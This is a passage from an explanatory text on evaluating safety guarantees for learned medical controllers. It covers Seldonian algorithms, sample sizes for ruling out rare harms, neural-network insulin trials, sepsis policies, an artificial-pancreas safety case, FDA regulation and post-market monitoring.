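D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from the data, and g is positive when that policy does more harm than the user allows. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Search the first part for a policy that should perform well and pass the safety test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's harm. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise report "no solution found".

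The split matters because a search through many policies tends to pick one whose harm looks low by chance, and testing that policy on records not used in the search avoids this bias.

The insulin experiment used a simulated person with type 1 diabetes and a bolus calculator, a formula that calculates a dose from a meal's carbohydrates and the current glucose level. The Seldonian algorithm adjusted the formula's two personal settings, on condition that low glucose did not become more common. It kept the chance of a harmful change below the permitted 5%, while a standard RL algorithm often returned settings that made low glucose more frequent. However, the Seldonian algorithm needed more data before it changed the settings.

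Choosing two settings for a whole day is far easier to evaluate than choosing every dose, because each day then needs only one weight. A simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much this matters. If the weighted outcomes lie between 0 and W, the safety margin is

$W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$

With 17,000 records and 95% confidence, a single decision with a largest weight of 2 has a margin of about 0.02, or two percentage points. Ten decisions have a largest weight of 1,024 and a margin of 9.6, which is useless for a survival probability because it can only range from 0 to 1. Sharper inequalities give smaller margins, but they can't make up for having only about 17 patients whose treatment matches the policy at all ten decisions. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija et al., 2021) therefore limits departures from the clinicians' behaviour where there are few records, and applies this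 to fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

The confidence level in these methods accounts for error from sampling patients, but not for unrecorded reasons for treatment or later changes in the patient population. The constraint is usually an average, so the objections to average limits in constrained MDPs also apply here.

### How many patients without an event

For rare harms it is simplest to count. If each patient has a probability p of severe harm, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put p below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that

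$0.999^n \le 0.05$

which takes 2,995 patients without a single event.

| Risk to rule out | Patients needed with no event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one patient has an event, the middle figure rises to about 4,740. The calculation assumes that patients are independent of one another and similar to future users, and the risk applies only to the study's follow-up period. As in conformal calibration, collecting more data from the same patients is no substitute for enrolling new ones.

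Trials need a lot of follow-up even for more common events. Suppose severe hypoglycaemia occurs twice per 100 patient-years with an existing pump. A new controller would need about 150 patient-years without an event before its developer could rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If the new controller had the same rate as the existing pump, about three events would be expected in that time, so the study would probably fail to rule out a higher rate. A proof can rule out particular causes of harm, such as stacked doses under a stated patient model, but a trial is still needed to look for the others.

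### Trials of learned insulin controllers

University of Virginia researchers trained the first neural network to dose insulin in a clinical trial. They trained it to reproduce the doses of their model predictive controller, which worked well but needed a lot of computation.

Such a copy is most likely to fail in unusual states. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, explain that common states dominate raw training data, so a network can become very accurate there and poor in rare ones. Sampling all states evenly is no cure, because in some regions a small change in the patient's state changes the dose a lot. Their method measures the distance between two examples by

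$J = (x_i-x_j)^{\top}S_x(x_i-x_j) + (u_i-u_j)^{\top}S_u(u_i-u_j)$

where x is the patient's state, u is the original controller's dose, and the two matrices set the importance of each difference. The training set is complete when every operating state has an example closer than a chosen distance and no two examples are that close to each other. Because doses count in the distance, examples are denser where the dose changes quickly. This made the networks about four times as accurate, and two of them received regulatory clearance for clinical testing.

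Castillo and colleagues suggest that their datasets may offer a formal certification of the training data's quality. That certificate doesn't extend to the network, which could still give unexpected doses between examples. A verifier could limit how far those doses stray. Suppose the original controller's dose at any state is within u_s of the dose in the nearest example, and a verifier proves that the network's dose stays within v of that example's dose throughout the surrounding region. The network's dose is then within u_s + v of the original controller's everywhere the dataset covers. Trials would still need to test whether simulated data cover every state that real patients reach.

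In the trial, fifteen adults spent 18 hours under each controller, in random order, while supervised in a hotel. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original, and below 70 mg/dL about 2% of the time with either. The network needed one-sixth of the computation. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) says this shows that the AI is safe, but adds that patients could not use the system without more research.

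The study could not detect enough to justify the word "safe". According to the registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* reproduces, the trial lacked the statistical power to test whether the network was no worse than the original. The trial excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis, or a seizure or loss of consciousness from low glucose, in the past year. The network was in use for a total of 270 hours, about eleven days. Even a controller that caused severe hypoglycaemia ten times as often as the existing pump in the earlier example would have a better than 99% chance of causing none in that time. The trial is good evidence that the network doses like the original under ordinary supervised conditions, which is what it was designed to examine.

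Later trials took place in people's homes. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent a week on AIDANET, the 11-kilobyte network described at the start, and a week on their usual care. AIDANET can work without meal announcements. Rodrigues and colleagues report that its doses never differed from those of the algorithm it copied when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where an error would do the most damage. The table compares these two trials with the hospital dosing adviser that Rodrigues and colleagues also review.

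| Trial | Duration | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network against original controller, 15 adults | 18 hours each | 86.1% v 87.5% | About 2% v 1.8% |
| AIDANET against usual care, 6 adults | 7 days each | 66.4% v 63.3% | 1.6% v 0.9% |
| Hospital adviser against senior endocrinologists | 5 days | 76.4% v 73.6% | Comparable |

Rodrigues and colleagues call AIDANET's time below 70 low, and it is well within the 4% goal. But at 23 minutes a day, it was nearly double the 13 minutes under usual care. With six people this may be chance, but a larger trial should check it first. The hospital result is firmer, though it covers only five days on specialist wards. The difference was 2.7 percentage points in the adviser's favour, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the data are hard to reconcile with an adviser more than about three points worse than the endocrinologists.

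The learned part can also be a predictor that feeds an ordinary dosing rule. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested the meal detector mentioned earlier in a randomised crossover trial. It missed one meal in six and had a false discovery rate of 16.6%, so about one detection in six involved no meal. A false detection is the more dangerous error because the system gives insulin for a meal the person has not eaten. *GlucOS* (2024) runs a learned meal predictor beside a simple controller that relies only on the sensor and the pump's own record. The predictor outperformed the simple controller in simulation and for the one person who used the system for real dosing. This result is encouraging for the design, but it is almost no evidence of how well the system would work for other people.

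Exercise is a harder test. BETTER's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises FCL@Home, a 12-day trial of fully automated insulin delivery in people aged 14 to 60. Time in range rose by six percentage points on average, and by about 13 in those with the poorest control at the start. But 16 of 82 supervised exercise sessions ended in low glucose that needed treatment. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which going for a run made a correctly computed dose too large. BETTER does not identify the controller as a neural network, so the trial is best read as evidence about full automation in general.

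Larger studies of AIDANET have been registered. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a crossover trial with a target of 40 participants, and UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* describes one in children. If none of 40 participants had a severe event, the result would still be compatible with a risk of 7% per person over the trial.

### Sepsis policies outside the database

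Learned sepsis policies have much less prospective evidence behind them than insulin controllers. *Transforming sepsis management* observes that few AI tools for sepsis get the real-world evaluation that other clinical interventions require. A lack of such testing has already caused problems in sepsis prediction, which is easier than choosing doses. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals had installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

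Zhao proposes testing a policy first by replaying old records and in simulation, then on other hospitals' data and in silent deployment, and only then through limited advice and controlled trials. In silent deployment, the policy runs on live patient data but nobody sees its recommendations. This can reveal missing inputs, delayed laboratory results and absurd doses without putting treatment at risk. It also raises a consent problem, since the system may compute something useful about a patient without the clinicians knowing.

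During silent deployment, the clinician's dose determines the patient's next state, and the policy then recommends a dose for that state. Silent deployment therefore tests many single decisions, as a network verifier does, but it does not test the closed loop, in which the policy's own doses affect the patient's later states. Only a trial in which some patients receive the policy's doses can test the closed loop.

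Once clinicians are willing to follow a policy, a small amount of randomisation would make its records far more useful. If a shield permits two fluid levels and clinicians consider both acceptable, software could choose between them at random with known probabilities. Analysts would then not have to guess why one patient got more fluid than another. Zhao recommends this kind of design, the micro-randomised trial, for phone-based health interventions. For sepsis, it would be defensible only where clinicians are undecided, which may be fairly often given the trials of restrictive and liberal fluids.

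### A safety case for a learned artificial pancreas

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Its main benefit is that it helps readers distinguish the claims supported by proof from those that are only assumed.

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, published a safety case for an artificial pancreas in which a neural network predicts glucose and a separate algorithm sets the dose. The top claim is that the controller is safe and effective. They split it in two:

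- If the glucose predictions are accurate, the dosing algorithm is safe and effective.
- The glucose predictor is safe and effective.

They develop only the second claim, and within it only the part about building the predictor, not the part about using it in the device. This leads to requirements for the predictor's accuracy, its agreement with physiology and its training data.

The network has three layers of 8, 8 and 6 units. It uses an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes. It was trained on 40 simulated days per virtual patient from the Simglucose simulator. Its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, below the study's limit of 12 mg/dL.

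Bagheri and colleagues then tried to verify the physiological requirements, and every one failed on the full range of the data. A small average error had concealed these failures, as it did in the insulin test of Kushner and colleagues. Bagheri and colleagues narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties passed. For example, when all readings were between 130 and 180 mg/dL, the network's predictions never changed by more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes. One proof on a larger network took 16 days.

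Narrowing a property can stop it from testing what it was meant to test. One version of a property meant to check that insulin lowers predicted glucose covered readings from 211 to 220 with a large recent insulin dose, and required the 30-minute prediction to be at most 230. A network that ignored insulin and predicted no change would pass. A stricter version, which covered readings from 212 to 222 and required a prediction below 220, passed on the small network and failed on the larger one. Choosing thresholds after seeing which ones pass also makes the evidence weaker than it looks, so a safety case should record the failed attempts.

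The data had larger gaps. Only 0.11% of the readings were low and 0.14% were high, so the accuracy figure almost entirely reflects performance at normal glucose. The data included no exercise and no elderly group. Bagheri and colleagues also removed ten of the 30 virtual patients because their simulated glucose became negative. This is impossible in a person, but it suggests that insulin had driven their glucose far too low, so the removal probably excluded the patients most prone to hypoglycaemia.

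| Claim | Suitable evidence | State of the published case |
|---|---|---|
| Doses are safe if predictions are accurate | Proof about the closed loop, with a patient model | Assumed |
| The predictor respects physiology | Network verification | Failed on full ranges, partly passed on narrow ones |
| The predictor is accurate | Tests on patients it has not seen | Simulated patients only |
| The data represent future users | Audit of the records | Too few extremes, no exercise |
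| The assembled device works in use | Trials and monitoring | Not developed |

There is also a mismatch between the two halves of the argument. A proof about the dosing algorithm would need a limit on the error of each prediction, like the margin ε in the glucose shield's theorem, but the predictor's requirement limits only the average error. An average error of 3 mg/dL allows an occasional error of 60 mg/dL, and a dosing algorithm proved safe only for errors up to 10 mg/dL would then have no guarantee. Such a safety case should state exactly what the dosing proof assumes about the predictor and check that the predictor's requirement guarantees it.

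Bagheri and colleagues mark each element that depends on whether the device is for one person or a population. This is sensible because changing the intended users can invalidate the training data, the thresholds and the proof all at once, even if the software stays the same.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices through three main routes. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device and requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval is the most demanding and covers the highest-risk devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that 510(k) allows gaps in evidence to pass from one device to the next, since the older device may never have had a good clinical test.

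In its 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems, the FDA asks for accurate glucose readings, safe doses and a usable design. Bagheri and colleagues think its most important demand is that the system not make episodes of low or high glucose more frequent or more severe. No proof about a network can establish this, because it is a claim about patients. In guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA has also suggested that manufacturers submit a safety case. The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class and requires manufacturers to keep collecting safety data after sale.

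Learned controllers raise a further difficulty because developers may want to retrain them. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer may later make without a new application, and how it will test them. For a verified network, the plan should require the manufacturer to rerun every proof on the new weights. A proof can fail after retraining even if average performance improves, as the two networks of Bagheri and colleagues illustrate.

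In September 2026 the FDA cleared MODI, a prescription app from DreaMed Diabetes, through the 510(k) route. According to *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026), the app uses glucose-sensor data and the injections patients log to recommend changes to their insulin doses. Clinicians don't set dosing parameters beforehand or approve each change. The app is only for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without mealtime insulin.

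Restricting the app to people with type 2 diabetes limits the risk, because they usually still make some insulin. Manual injection also limits it, because a patient can question a recommendation that a pump would deliver automatically. But the app relies on the patient's log. If a patient forgets to inject and the log shows a dose, the app may treat that dose as too small and recommend a larger one. A reviewer should therefore find out the largest single increase the app can recommend, how soon another can follow, and what the app does when the log and the glucose readings disagree. The first two are hard limits that a developer can prove quickly, and they hold however the learned part behaves.

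Authorisation is generally a poor guide to how much clinical evidence a device has. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 to registered trials and 12 to published papers. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. About 78% of the devices were for radiology, and three of the 34 trials concerned treatment.

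The title's "3 actually tested" overstates the finding somewhat. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed trials that the summaries didn't mention. Their definition of a patient-centred outcome also excludes physiological measurements with no direct link to clinical events, so a large, careful insulin trial with time in range as its main outcome might not have counted. Even so, the share is so small that a hospital should ask for the trial and give the clearance little weight as evidence of benefit.

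### What to monitor, and when to withdraw a guarantee

Patients, sensors and clinical practice keep changing after a trial ends. Zhao recommends monitoring the policy's actions, outcomes in each patient group, clinicians' overrides and data quality, and reviewing the policy or returning to the earlier system when something shifts materially. For a policy with a proof, the records should also include what is needed to check whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

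| The proof assumes that | Record | Stop relying on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs stay in the verified ranges | Every input outside them | At once, for that patient |
| The patient matches the patient model | Predicted and measured glucose or drug level | When the difference exceeds the proof's error bound |
| The predictor exceeds its margin at most 1% of the time | Failures by patient and group | When there are too many to be chance |
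| Sensor error is at most b | Paired blood measurements | After a confirmed error above b |
| The network is the verified one | Software version | After any change, until the proof has been rerun |
| People follow the instructions | Overrides, missed doses, manual injections | When their behaviour leaves the cases covered |

Most of these checks concern one patient and need no statistics. If a vancomycin patient's kidneys begin to fail, the elimination rate assumed in the proof no longer applies, even if it held for earlier patients. The controller should detect this from the drug level or kidney tests before the next dose.

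Checking a predictor's failure rate does require statistics. Suppose the margin should fail in at most 1% of patient-weeks. In 1,000 patient-weeks, about ten failures would be normal, and 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time if failures are independent. Twenty failures are good grounds for withdrawing the claim. But a manufacturer that tests every week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, giving each test a threshold of about 0.1%, or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data. The manufacturer has to fix the rule beforehand, because once its product is on the market it has an incentive to explain away a bad week.

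Severe events are too rare to serve as the main warning sign, because many people may be harmed before a doubled rate of severe hypoglycaemia is statistically clear. Prediction errors, shield interventions and time with glucose below 54 mg/dL accumulate much faster and can trigger an investigation earlier. The developer should still fully reconstruct every severe event. If the event happened under the conditions the proof assumes, the patient model, the software or the requirement is wrong, and the developer should withdraw the guarantee for everyone until it knows which. If the event happened outside those conditions, the developer has to find out how often other patients leave them.

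When a guarantee is withdrawn, the patient's treatment continues under the fallback, which someone must be able to carry out at any hour. Developers should test the fallback in the same trials as the policy, without telling nurses or patients in advance when it will start.
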